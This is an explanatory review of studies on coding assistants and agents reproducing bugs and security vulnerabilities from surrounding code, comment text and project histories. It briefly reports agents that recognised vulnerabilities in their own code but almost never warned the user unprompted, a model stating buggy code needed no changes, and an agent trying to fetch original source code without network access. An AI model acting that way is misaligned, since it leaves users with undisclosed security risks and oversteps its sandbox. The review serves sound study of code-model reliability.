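Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment, so it stays in the file but doesn't run. A model still receives the comment with the rest of the code. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,403 popular Python repositories and found commented-out code in 13% of the files. The researchers restored this code in the files where doing so caused no syntax errors, and in 19% of those files the restored code contained defects.

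To test the effect, they collected 1,000 files in which CodeQL, a program that searches code for known error patterns, had found a defect. In each file, they cut out the defective lines and put them back as a comment, from one to eight lines above the gap or one to three lines below it. Using all 11 positions gave 11,000 prompts. They asked two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, to fill the gap, running each with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CodeQL then checked whether the new code contained the original defect.

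In one file, the original code opened an encrypted connection by calling `ssl.wrap_socket` without choosing a protocol version, which can lead to outdated encryption. Copilot repeated the call and left out the version when the old code appeared in a comment above the gap, but specified a secure version when the comment was absent.

Huang and colleagues also tested prompts with no added comment, with only the first half of the defective comment, and with the comment enclosed in "Vulnerable" tags. The table gives the number of outputs per 1,000 that contained the original defect, averaged over the 11 comment positions for prompts that had a comment.

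| Assistant and model | No comment | Full defective comment | First half only | Tagged as vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 483 | 432 | 453 |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 502 | 475 | 498 |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 533 | 562 | 562 |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 717 | 695 | 688 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 58.17%, is a relative increase, not a share of outputs. It comes from Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the comment was three lines below the gap. Defects rose from 416 to 658 per 1,000, an increase of 24.2 percentage points. The average increase over all positions was between 8.6 and 12.8 points, depending on the assistant and model. The smallest change, from 589 to 598, could easily be due to chance.

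"Defect" also has a broad meaning here. Of the 1,000 samples, 207 were security vulnerabilities and 340 were maintainability problems, which make code harder to change but don't necessarily make it behave incorrectly.

Even without a defective comment, the assistants recreated the original defect in 39–59% of cases (first column of the table). The rest of each file was written to work with the defective lines, so it may have led the models to reproduce them. Some of these defects are also common coding habits, and the models may have seen the original files in training. The researchers used files updated after December 2022, which is too early to rule this out for models released in 2024.

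Another control used a comment of the same length containing random, defect-free code. It always produced fewer defects than the defective comment, so the comment's content mattered, not just its presence. In Copilot, the defect count changed little when harmless comments were added above the gap. In other cases they often changed it, so the harmless comment is a fairer baseline than the empty one used for the 58.17% figure.

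Huang and colleagues conclude from the results with half a comment that the assistants reason their way to the complete defect rather than simply copying it. The results clearly show that the assistants did not need the whole snippet, but they don't establish that the assistants reasoned, because the first half can contain the important part. In the encryption example, it includes the call to `ssl.wrap_socket`, and the flaw is something missing from that call. A model could copy that much and finish the line the way it usually does, especially since it often wrote the same defect with no comment at all. In Copilot, half a comment also did less harm than a whole one, as we would expect if it were copying.

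The warning tags had little consistent effect. Defects fell somewhat in three of the four combinations and rose in the fourth, and in all four they remained more common than without a comment. An explicit instruction to ignore the commented-out code removed at most 21.84% of the defects. CodeQL checked only for the defect that the researchers had removed from each file, so the experiment cannot show whether the comments also led to other kinds of mistakes.

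In Copilot, the defective comment raised the number of defects by 5–13% when it was above the gap and by 44–58% when it was below, with both models. Cursor showed no such pattern with the same models, so the cause is probably the way Copilot builds its prompts. Huang and colleagues suspect fill-in-the-middle completion. *From Completion to Editing* describes the standard format, in which the code above the gap comes first and the code below it second. If Copilot uses this format, the code below the gap is the last thing the model receives before it starts writing. Copilot's documentation does not make clear whether it uses this format.

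### Reused code that was correct somewhere else

In the experiments on comments and neighboring functions, the flawed code would be wrong in any program. Other code is correct in one program but wrong in another. *Coding in a Bubble*, which reported GPT-4o's 15.5-point context gap, examines what happens when a model has to adapt such code to a new context.

One example is a class that stores several on-off settings in a single number, using 1 for the first setting, 2 for the second, 4 for the third and so on. The reused code combines two values with `+`. This works for 1 and 2, which make 3, but combining 1 with itself should give 1, and addition gives 2. The class needs the operator `|`, which switches on every setting that is on in either value. Given the reused code and the class, GPT-4o kept the `+` and assigned it a probability of essentially 100%. It wrote `|` when the researchers replaced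 the `+` with a placeholder or with `-`, which is wrong in any program that is supposed to combine values.

To make such bugs in large numbers, the researchers took correct methods from a benchmark of Python classes and masked parts of them, such as conditions, constants or function calls. Four models filled in the masked parts from a description of the method, without seeing the rest of the class. The researchers kept the 3,683 versions that failed the tests inside the class. They then gave the models these versions along with the class and asked for an adapted method, with the temperature set to 0.

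In the table, each model works on the bugs it generated itself. The last two columns cover a smaller set of cases for which the researchers also had an isolated bug, one that is wrong in any setting.

| Model | Pass@1 with context bugs | Pass@1 with placeholders | Context bugs, smaller set | Isolated bugs, smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.2% | 68.7% | 49.4% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.2% | 71.1% | 46.7% | 50.7% |
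| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 54.7% | 71.9% | 48.0% | 53.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 55.8% | 70.8% | 52.1% | 56.7% |

The first two columns differ by 15 to 18 points, partly because the placeholders mark the places that need attention, while a model given the flawed version has to find those places first. In the comparison with isolated bugs, neither version marks the location, and pass rates were only 4 to 6 points lower for context bugs. The rate at which models restored the correct code at the faulty location was 15 to 18 points higher when the bug was isolated.

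Quality inference does not easily explain this difference. An isolated bug is the clearer sign of a careless author, so a model that matched the author's standard should have done worse after isolated bugs. The models did better, probably because they could detect the problem inside the method. In a card game that needs exactly four numbers, for example, the code with the isolated bug produced three numbers and then checked for five, and models corrected the contradiction. The code with the context bug produced five and checked for five, which is consistent but breaks the rules of the game, and models kept the error.

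The researchers also examined 1,250 failed adaptations by hand. In nearly 60% of them, the model overlooked the bug and reproduced it. In up to 30%, it changed the faulty code but did not fix it, and in up to about 10%, it fixed the bug but introduced a new one. Pass rates alone do not distinguish between these kinds of failure.

When models reproduced a bug, they gave its tokens an average probability of 0.983. The average is high partly because a model at temperature 0 outputs only the tokens it ranks first. But a token can rank first with a probability of 0.4, so 0.983 still means that the models gave the alternatives very little probability. For a flaw that depends on one such token, even sampling at temperature 1 would produce a different token only about once in 60 attempts.

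The task encourages copying because most of the code the model has to adapt is correct, so leaving a line alone is usually right. The model fails when it doesn't notice a line that is wrong. To check this, the researchers took 50 cases where a model had overlooked the bug and asked for an explanation along with the code. The model still missed the bug in 49 cases and found and fixed it in the other. In one of the 49 failures, Qwen3-Coder-Plus stated that the code was correct and needed no changes.

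So the models copied the reused code with high confidence because it looked right, and nothing about it suggested a careless author. The shop discount example is similar, but with the reused code, the rule that made the code wrong was in the context, and the models often failed to apply it.

Models were also slightly worse at catching their own mistakes. After adjusting for overall ability, all four scored lowest on the bugs they generated themselves. If each model's lowest score had fallen on one of the four sets of bugs at random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 256. The differences in pass rate were small, often around one percentage point, but their direction makes sense because a model that once rated a piece of code as the most plausible option is likely to rate it as plausible again.

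## Replays of real bugs from project histories

Programmers' own mistakes make a more realistic test than flipped operators or bugs generated by a model. Software projects keep their past versions, so researchers can find a line that later proved to be a bug, give a model the code above it and let the model continue. They know both the buggy line and its correction, so they can check whether the model writes the bug, the fix or something else.

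Replaying a real bug tests whether a model assigns the bug a higher probability than its fix. Each bug comes with only one version of the preceding code, so the replay does not test whether flaws in that code make the bug more probable.

### One-statement bugs

Jesse and colleagues replayed "simple, stupid bugs" from Java projects. A programmer can fix such a bug by changing a single statement, for example by correcting a variable name. These bugs occur about once per 1,600 lines and are easy to fix but hard to find. The researchers excluded duplicates and bugs whose fix came with other changes, which left 16,899. Each model wrote 64 tokens, and its answer counted as the known bug or the known fix only if it matched the whole statement, ignoring spacing.

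| Model | Known bug | Known fix | Neither | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 160 million parameters | 3,429 | 1,635 | 11,835 | 2.10 |
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion | 3,924 | 2,096 | 10,879 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 3,709 | 1,911 | 11,279 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |
| Codex Cushman (smaller) | 3,775 | 1,833 | 11,291 | 2.06 |
| Codex Davinci (larger) | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |

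Codex therefore wrote the known bug about twice as often as the known fix. But this ratio covers only the answers that matched one or the other. Across all 16,899 cases, the larger Codex model wrote the bug in 26%, the fix in 13% and something else in 60%. The researchers inspected 401 of its unmatched answers and found that 4.7% were equivalent to the fix, 3.5% were equivalent to the bug and about 90% were wrong in other ways. If those shares hold for all the unmatched answers, counting the equivalent ones lowers the ratio from 1.96 to about 1.75.

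In all three model families, larger models predicted programmers' code better and also reproduced more of the known bugs, but the number of fixes they produced grew faster. From the smallest CodeGen model to the largest, reproduced bugs rose by 16% and fixes by 72%.

Jesse and colleagues then added a comment above the missing statement. A separate model wrote the comment from either the fixed or the buggy code.

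| Model | Comment | Known bug | Known fix | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Davinci | none | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |
| Codex Davinci | from fixed code | 5,329 | 5,149 | 1.03 |
| Codex Davinci | from buggy code | 6,072 | 3,880 | 1.56 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | none | 4,299 | 3,296 | 1.30 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | from fixed code | 3,540 | 3,215 | 1.10 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | from buggy code | 4,204 | 2,738 | 1.54 |

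A comment based on the fixed code reveals part of the fix, so comments based on the buggy code are a better test of whether commenting itself helps. Jesse and colleagues conclude that it does, because even these comments improved Codex's ratio. However, both kinds of comment also made Codex write more bugs, by 20% and 36%. Describing the next statement probably helps the model produce something close to it, whether buggy or fixed. For all seven PolyCoder and CodeGen models, comments based on the buggy code reduced the number of fixes and made the ratio worse.

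In another test, the prompt began with the buggy code under the heading "Buggy Java" and the correct code under "Fixed Java". Codex then wrote the bug in 6,565 cases and the fix in 6,055, so the labels did little to make it produce the correct version.

### The Defects4J replay

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, ran a similar test on 546 bugs from Defects4J, the collection of Java bugs also used in the work on surprisal and repair. They gave seven models the code above each bug and scored only the first line of the answer. For comparison, they chose 546 ordinary lines of the same statement types, from the same files where possible.

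One of the bugs involves two objects, `p1` and `p2`, that each need an iterator. The programmer had set `iterator2` to `p1.getPathIterator(null)` instead of `p2.getPathIterator(null)`, so the second iterator stepped through the first object. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

A single line can't run on its own, so Guo and colleagues scored each answer by its similarity to the historical bug and to the fix. They averaged two measures, each between 0 and 1. The first is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both lines in the same order, divided by the length of the longer line. For the second, they divided the number of single-character edits needed to turn one line into the other by that same length, then subtracted the result from 1. They counted an answer that scored below 0.4 against both versions as neither. They counted any other answer as correct or buggy according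 to which version it resembled more.

| Model | Exact fix | Near fix | Exact bug | Near bug | Exact copies among buggy answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 151 | 26 | 152 | 32 | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 101 | 91 | 87 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 107 | 59 | 95 | 38% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 57 | 76 | 42 | 105 | 29% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 31 | 64 | 27 | 88 | 23% |
| CodeGen-350M | 30 | 97 | 26 | 119 | 18% |
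| Gemma-7B | 34 | 88 | 18 | 102 | 15% |

On average, each model gave 151 correct answers and 149 buggy ones, and the other 246 or so resembled neither version. The paper's accuracy figures for GPT-4 count only exact matches, which were 67 of the 546 fixes (12.27%) and 163 of the 546 ordinary lines (29.85%).

The paper also reports that 44.44% of the answers classed as buggy were identical to the historical bugs. The published counts give a lower figure of 415 out of 1,043, or 39.8%, and the average of the seven models' rates is 36.7%. Exact copies make up about 11% of all answers. GPT-4o's reported rate of 82.61% is 152 of its 184 buggy answers, and those 152 copies are 27.84% of its 546 answers.

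The near-even split between correct and buggy answers is weak evidence, because a bug and its fix often differ by only a few characters. In the shop discount example, with orders in whole euros, the bug is `total > 100` and the fix is `total >= 100`. A model that writes `total > 99` is correct, but the line's similarity is 0.73 to the bug and 0.67 to the fix, so the scoring counts it as buggy. If such details decide most of the near matches, the totals will be roughly equal whatever the models prefer. In a check with ten volunteers, the scoring agreed with 83.7% of 300 human judgments, but with only 73.8% for lines in the near-fix category.

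Exact matches are more reliable, and here the models wrote the fix 495 times and the bug 415 times. Jesse and colleagues found more bugs than fixes. CodeGen-350M wrote 30 exact fixes and 26 exact bugs in this test but nearly twice as many bugs as fixes in theirs, so newer models don't fully explain the difference. The longer fixes in the one-statement collection are harder to match exactly, which may explain some of it.

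Guo and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers. It reproduced the fix exactly 76 times and the bug exactly 65 times. Including near matches, it gave 192 correct answers and 178 buggy ones. Reasoning may help less here than in the running-total experiment because the code above a bug does not always show which version is right.

### Bugs that follow correct code

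The code before a historical bug is usually correct. In the iterator example, a correct line that sets the first iterator from `p1` would be enough to make `p1` likely on the next line, where it is wrong. A model can therefore produce a bug by copying a pattern from correct code. These replays show that some bugs are the predictable choice at their location, but not that models write worse code because the surrounding code is flawed.

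The comparison with ordinary lines does not show this either, because a line that a programmer got wrong is probably harder than a typical line of the same type.

### Memorized benchmark code

A model might also write a historical bug because that exact file was in its training data, which is how Guo and colleagues interpret the exact copies. Defects4J dates from 2014, and its projects are popular. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) reports that 80% of the Defects4J repositories are in The Stack, a public dataset used to train code models. It also measures how often models exactly predict the next five tokens in the fixed versions of Defects4J files and in Java repositories from 2024.

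A CodeGen model with 6 billion parameters predicted 82% of the sequences from Defects4J and 48% of those from the new repositories, which strongly suggests memorization. The gap was smaller for Gemma 2 27B (64% and 50%) and Llama 3.1 8B (44% and 38%). The new code may differ from Defects4J in other ways, so memorization may not explain the whole gap. The scores on new code show that models often predict short sequences they have probably never seen, so one matching line does not prove that a model memorized it.

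Ramos and colleagues tested only the fixed files. The buggy version of each file is nearly identical to the fixed one, so their scores cannot show which version a model remembers. A replay would underestimate how often a model makes that kind of mistake in new code if the model remembers the fix, and overestimate it if the model remembers the bug.

Guo and colleagues repeated their test on ConDefects, a collection of newer bugs from October 2021 to September 2023. They report consistent results, and GPT-4o's correct and buggy answers did stay nearly even, at 542 and 567 out of 1,899. But the share of exact copies among its buggy answers fell from 83% on Defects4J to 21% on ConDefects. For Gemma-7B, the only other model in this check, the share rose slightly, from 15% to 19%, so the newer bugs were not generally harder to copy. GPT-4o most likely memorized Defects4J, which makes the higher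 figure a poor guide to how it treats unfamiliar code. On ConDefects, it wrote the exact fix 212 times and the exact bug 117 times. Some of these bugs may also have been in its training data, since the model came out in 2024.

Memorization is harder to assess for the one-statement bugs. Programmers had fixed all of them by February 2019, before OpenAI collected Codex's training data, so Jesse and colleagues argue that Codex was most likely trained on the fixed versions. But old copies of code remain online, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues, who later studied the same bugs, found cases where a model's training data contained both versions.

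The problem persists with coding agents. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve a project's original source code in half of its runs, though it had no network access. GLM 5.3 stated in 64% of its reasoning traces that it recalled the original code.

### Why surviving bugs look ordinary

These results and the finding that buggy lines are more surprising on average can both be true of the same bugs. Suppose a model faces 100 places where programmers made a mistake. In 75 of them, it gives the bug a probability of 1%, the fix 20% and some other line 30%. In the remaining 25, it gives the bug 50% and the fix 25%. The average surprisal is 5.2 bits for the bugs and 2.2 bits for the fixes, so the bugs are much less predictable on average. The 75 improbable bugs raise that average, but greedy decoding never produces them. It writes the other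 line in those 75 places and the bug in the remaining 25, with no fixes.

Bug collections also overrepresent plausible mistakes. Programmers often notice when they type something odd, and the compiler or a test catches many slips, so the bugs that enter a project's history are mostly ones that looked normal to the programmers who wrote them. One-statement bugs are an extreme case. Jesse and colleagues cite earlier studies in which static analysis and automated build checks failed to catch them. One such bug is the copied variable name in Netty, which Ray and colleagues found more predictable than its correction.

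How long the one-statement bugs lasted fits this explanation. The bugs that Codex reproduced had originally lasted a median of 265 commits, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fix and 121 for those where it wrote neither. Jesse and colleagues warn that bugs written by Codex may take longer to fix. However, these histories describe human bugs, and a simpler reading is that mistakes that are predictable to a model also look normal to people. The long-lived bugs that Ray and colleagues studied also fit this reading.

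Selection also makes it hard to compare models with people. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, replayed 153 vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects. Copilot reproduced the original vulnerability in 51 cases, wrote the fix in 39 and wrote something else in 63. The researchers conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, since it often avoided the flaw. But the sample includes only cases where a programmer had made the mistake, so the human failure rate is 100% by construction. Another programmer starting from the same code would probably have avoided many of these mistakes too.

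In the same study, whenever Copilot's code for a case of missing input validation matched either the vulnerable or the fixed version, it matched the vulnerable one. Code that omits a check can consist entirely of ordinary lines. In one example, the prompt stopped where a check should have gone, and Copilot went straight on to the next step.

### Coding agents given the original task

Replays with coding agents start from the programmer's task instead of an unfinished line, and run tests that can detect the old flaw however the code is written. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 105 memory-safety vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects and gave agents each repository as it stood just before the programmer introduced the flaw. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code in 46.7% of cases. In 23.8% of all cases, the code worked, avoided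 the old vulnerability and raised no new warnings from a security scanner. Some of the other working code may also have been safe, because about half of the scanner's warnings were false alarms.

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to ordinary software defects. It used 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the later change repaired a defect introduced by the earlier one, after a median of 88 days. Agents received only the earlier task. Across eleven models, they completed it in an average of 60.7% of cases, but they completed it and also passed the tests for the later repair in only 14.8%. About three-quarters of the working solutions therefore failed at least one of those tests.

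When told about the defect and asked to repair it, five of the models succeeded in 91.2% of cases. The same five had avoided it unprompted in only 19.9%, so lack of skill was not the main cause. In one task, the models had to change the order of operations in a Python library. Users often passed in a generator, which a program can read only once, and the change made the library read it twice. All eleven models missed the problem, which was eventually repaired with a single line that stored the values first.

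Patel and colleagues point out that a model that had memorized the later repair would score higher, and the scores are low. However, a model that had memorized the original change might reproduce its defect. Asking agents to consider unstated edge cases raised the share of tasks completed without the defect for two of the three models tested, from 18.4% to 31.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.5% to 32.6% for Claude Opus 5, but lowered it from 17.0% to 13.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

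## Repository experiments: assistants and agents among insecure code

To test whether flawed context makes a bug more likely, researchers have to give a model the same task twice, once near secure code and once near insecure code. Replays of historical bugs don't include this comparison. Several recent studies make it for vulnerabilities, most of them in whole repositories.

Vulnerabilities suit this kind of experiment because researchers can test for them by attacking the finished program. An exploit is an input or a series of requests that triggers a vulnerability, such as a request for a file outside the folder that users may read. A successful exploit shows that the program is vulnerable, whatever its code looks like, but a failed one doesn't rule out other vulnerabilities.

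Static analysis, the method behind tools such as CodeQL, is less reliable than running exploits. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 28,984 model-written programs that passed their functional tests. The methods gave different results for 36.8% of the programs. Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that the exploits broke and flagged 27% of those that the exploits did not break.

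A program with a missing security check usually works normally, so an agent that runs the project's tests gets no warning. Tests are more likely to expose an ordinary bug that the agent has copied. Insecure code in a repository may therefore affect the agent's work more than code with ordinary bugs does.

### Completion and next-edit tools

An early study of GitHub Copilot, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), included a small experiment with a task prone to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. Adding a secure or a vulnerable function to the prompt changed how secure Copilot's own code was. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, one of the researchers, warned in NYU Tandon's *Award-winning Tandon researchers are exposing the flaws underwriting AI-generated code* that the tool could have "a multiplication effect", reinforcing the habits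 of programmers who pay little attention to security.

Newer editors also offer next-edit suggestions. The tool predicts the programmer's next change, which may be elsewhere in the file or in another file, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. The tool's context includes recently viewed files and recent edits, even ones the programmer has undone. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) planted insecure code or secrets in one of these sources at a time. They tested an open model called Zeta and four editors: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Trae and Zed.

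In one scenario, the programmer typed a password or similar secret into the code and immediately deleted it. Zeta suggested putting it back in every trial, and the editors did so in 90% of trials. In another, the recent edits built database queries unsafely, while the code at the cursor used a safe method. Zeta adopted the unsafe method in 33% of trials. The editors did so in 55%, with rates ranging from 0% for Zed to 80% for Cursor. Each editor had only ten trials per scenario.

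There were no matching trials with clean context, so these rates are not context gaps. Models often write insecure code on their own. When nothing in the context pointed to a weak encryption or hashing method, Zeta still chose one in 90% of trials and the editors in 57.5%. The deleted secret is stronger evidence that the context influenced the model, since a model is unlikely to come up with the same secret by itself.

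### New applications beside secure or insecure ones

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, reports the most direct test with coding agents. In the first experiment, an agent writes a web backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server, from a short description and a detailed specification of the requests the backend must handle. The experiment has 96 tasks, covering 24 applications in four programming languages each.

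Besides the new application, the project folder contains zero to five finished ones. The new application does not depend on these neighbors, and the basic prompt does not mention them. Every neighbor has a secure and an insecure version, and both pass all functional tests. The versions differ only in patches for seven classes of vulnerability, such as SQL injection and poorly protected passwords. In the main comparison, at least one of each neighbor's vulnerability classes could also occur in the new application.

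Sun and colleagues ran three agents on every task, three times per condition. A program succeeded only if it passed all functional tests and resisted all exploits. The table shows the percentage-point change in the success rate compared with having no neighbors. A few entries are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Insecure neighbors | Secure neighbors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
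| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

Each agent wrote 288 programs per condition, so the average loss of 3.4 points is about ten programs. For any one agent, a difference that small could be due to chance. The pattern across agents is more convincing, because all three did worse beside insecure applications and better beside secure ones. When the prompt told the agents to follow the existing style, increasing the number of neighboring applications from one to five strengthened both effects for all three.

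The scoring may understate the effect, because a program fails if one exploit succeeds and further vulnerabilities cannot lower its score. Sun and colleagues therefore also made the neighboring code vulnerable to one class of exploit at a time and counted how often exploits of that class succeeded against the new application. The largest increases were for poorly protected credentials, access to files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser.

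The researchers then used neighboring code whose vulnerabilities could not occur in the new application. They again told the agents to follow the existing style, which should have made any effect easier to see. The changes were small and inconsistent, with no sign that insecure code made the agents careless in general. Of the four explanations for a context gap, this result supports pattern copying and convention-following more than quality inference and lost ability.

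This result does not rule out quality inference, because 288 programs per agent are too few to detect an effect of one or two points. In another test, the neighboring code was insecure for one vulnerability class but handled the class under test securely, and the changes were again small and inconsistent. However, the agents could copy the secure handling, which might have hidden a general decline.

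### The same function beside secure or insecure code

The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, and its effects were much larger. Sun and colleagues selected 20 vulnerabilities from CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known memory-safety vulnerabilities with their fixes and exploits. In a memory-safety vulnerability, a program reads or writes memory that it should not access. The 20 came from five projects, including the video library FFmpeg and the XML library libxml2.

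For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the code that the fix had changed and asked an agent to write it again from a short description that did not mention the security requirement. Other code in the repository did a similar job, and the researchers prepared one version of the repository in which that code was more secure and another in which it was less secure. The task was the same in both.

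One of the tasks comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The missing code builds the path of a new file by adding a two-byte identifier to the path of the parent folder. It stores the result in an array of fixed size. If the parent's path already fills the array, the two extra bytes land outside it. To prevent this, the code has to return an error when the following condition is true:

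`p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2`

Another file, for a different type of card, contains almost the same function, with the check in the secure repository and without it in the insecure one. In the two runs that the paper reproduces, GPT-5.6 Sol found this function and copied its logic. In the secure repository, it wrote that it was applying the block "verbatim", and its code included the check and survived the exploit. In the insecure repository, it copied the same steps without the check, and the exploit crashed the program.

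In the insecure repository, the agent left out the check on the path's length, as the surrounding code did. Every line it wrote there was ordinary code, and the same lines were safe when the check came before them. The published transcripts omit the agent's reasoning, so they do not show whether it considered the length of the path.

Over five attempts at each of the 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure results fell from 91% in the secure repositories to 42% in the insecure ones. This 49-point drop was the largest among the five models; the smallest was 25 points, and the average was 35.4. It is equivalent to about ten of the 20 tasks changing from always secure to always vulnerable. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although 20 tasks from five projects are a narrow sample.

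These agents ran on reasoning models. In the running-total experiment, reasoning protected Qwen3 from its own earlier errors when the context contained all the necessary information. In the repository experiment, the agents still often reproduced the vulnerability, even though the researchers had checked that each repository contained the information needed to write secure code.

The average gap of 35.4 points is more than four times the 7.8 points for web backends. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' greater reliance on surrounding code, since an agent must read the project to complete a missing piece of a function. The choice of tasks probably matters too. Of the 804 vulnerabilities whose fix changed a single function, only 253 had sufficiently similar code elsewhere. The researchers reviewed about 50 of these by hand and kept the 20 that suited the experiment. The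 result therefore applies to cases where the repository contains a close template, and the average gap over all programming tasks would be smaller.

The gap also combines help from secure code with harm from insecure code. The tasks depend on the rest of the repository, so there was no neutral version to compare with. In the backend experiment, help from secure neighbors made up more than half of the gap, and the same could be true here. The functional check only required a program to compile, so some results counted as secure may not have done what the description asked.

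### Recognizing a flaw and avoiding it

Sun and colleagues next questioned three agents about vulnerable code they had just written for the C and C++ tasks. In one copy of the conversation, they asked the agent to review its code for bugs. In another copy, they asked why it had written the code that way. A review counted only if it identified the specific vulnerability, and an explanation counted only if it said the code followed another place with a similar vulnerability. The researchers also checked whether the agent had warned the user before anyone asked.

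| Model | Identified the vulnerability in review | Cited similar vulnerable code | Warned the user unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

On average, the agents identified the vulnerability in their own code in 69.9% of reviews, so they could usually recognize the flaw but had not used that ability while writing. Patel and colleagues found a similar difference with ordinary defects, which agents could usually repair but rarely avoided. However, their agents received a description of the defect, while the agents here received only a general question about bugs.

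The high recognition rate seems to conflict with *Coding in a Bubble*, in which asking models to explain their code hardly helped them notice bugs. But those models wrote the explanation together with the code, while these agents used newer models and reviewed finished code in a separate step. The same model can copy a flaw and then report it, perhaps because an unfinished function next to a similar one makes the model likely to write similar code, while a question about bugs makes it likely to list possible faults.

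The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so these figures do not measure how often an agent would also flag secure code. Frequent false alarms would make recognition less useful.

The agents' explanations are weaker evidence. They cited similar vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases, and Sun and colleagues conclude that agents may put consistency with the repository ahead of security. But a model's explanation of its behavior may not describe the actual cause. The agent can see in its history that it read the other function, and the resemblance is obvious, so it could give the same explanation whether it noticed the missing check and left it out for consistency or never noticed it.

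The small number of warnings makes the second possibility more plausible, since an agent that knowingly accepted a risk would have had a reason to mention it. The comparison between the two repositories is much stronger evidence that the similar code caused the flaws, because the researchers changed only that code.

### Adding one insecure example

Yu and colleagues separated the helpful effects of context from the harmful ones by changing one piece at a time. Their benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 tasks based on published vulnerabilities in 51 projects and seven programming languages. As in the C and C++ experiment, the model replaces a removed piece of code, and the description mentions no attack or defense. Each task has functional tests and an exploit, so the results distinguish programs that are secure, broken, or working but exploitable.

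When six models received only the file they had to complete, 56.9% of their programs worked, but only 12.6% both worked and were secure. The other 44.3% worked but were exploitable, so more than three-quarters of the working programs were vulnerable even without code from other files in the context.

The researchers then supplied the parts of each repository that matter for security. These included safeguards, such as functions that check inputs or permissions, and the code that an attacker's input passes through. This context raised the share of secure programs to 24.8%.

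For 74 tasks, the repository also contained an insecure example, meaning code that processed the same untrusted input without a check and was exploitable in the same way. Adding one such example to the security-related context, which still included the safeguard, raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised it by only 0.6 points, so the extra length explains little of the increase.

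However, an insecure example also shows the model how to do the task, so the 6.3 points may include exploitable programs that would otherwise have failed their functional tests rather than been secure.

Taking safeguards away had effects of similar size:

| Safeguard removed | Change in secure programs (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Safe version of an operation | −8.1 |
| Input checks | −6.7 |
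| Rules on who may do what | −5.2 |
| Requirements on the calling code | −3.9 |

Replacing the safeguard with irrelevant code of the same length caused nearly the same losses as an insecure example did. Of the secure programs lost, 56% to 62% became exploitable and the rest no longer worked.

In one task, GPT-5.4 had to rewrite the code that reads GIF files in the image library libjpeg-turbo. The original code divided by zero if an image had a width of zero. Given any of four contexts that lacked a check for zero, the model in every run wrote working code that a zero-width GIF could exploit. When the context included the library's reader for Targa images, which rejects zero-width images, the model reproduced the check in every run.

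The 6.3-point increase is much smaller than the 35.4-point gap in the C and C++ repositories, but the two experiments changed different things. Yu and colleagues added one insecure example and left the safeguard in place, while Sun and colleagues compared repositories whose similar code was mostly secure or mostly insecure. A copying mechanism would produce a smaller effect when the context contains both patterns, as in the cache model.

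Imitation also explains only part of the insecure code. Yu and colleagues sorted 21,945 exploitable programs by likely cause, allowing more than one cause per program. About 19% closely resembled an insecure example in the context, although a manual check suggested that only 72% of these labels were right. In 44%, the context did not include an adequate safeguard from the repository.

### What agents choose to read

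Agents find their own context by searching the repository. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,305 runs of SWE-agent and Claude Code. The agents read the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of runs. On tasks whose repositories contained an insecure example, they read such an example in 43–51% of runs.

The agents mostly searched for code that did the same job as the missing code. About 71% of their searches named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept. These searches easily find unfixed code with the same purpose, because it often resembles the missing code. A safeguard may be harder to find this way, since it may be in a separate module and look quite different.

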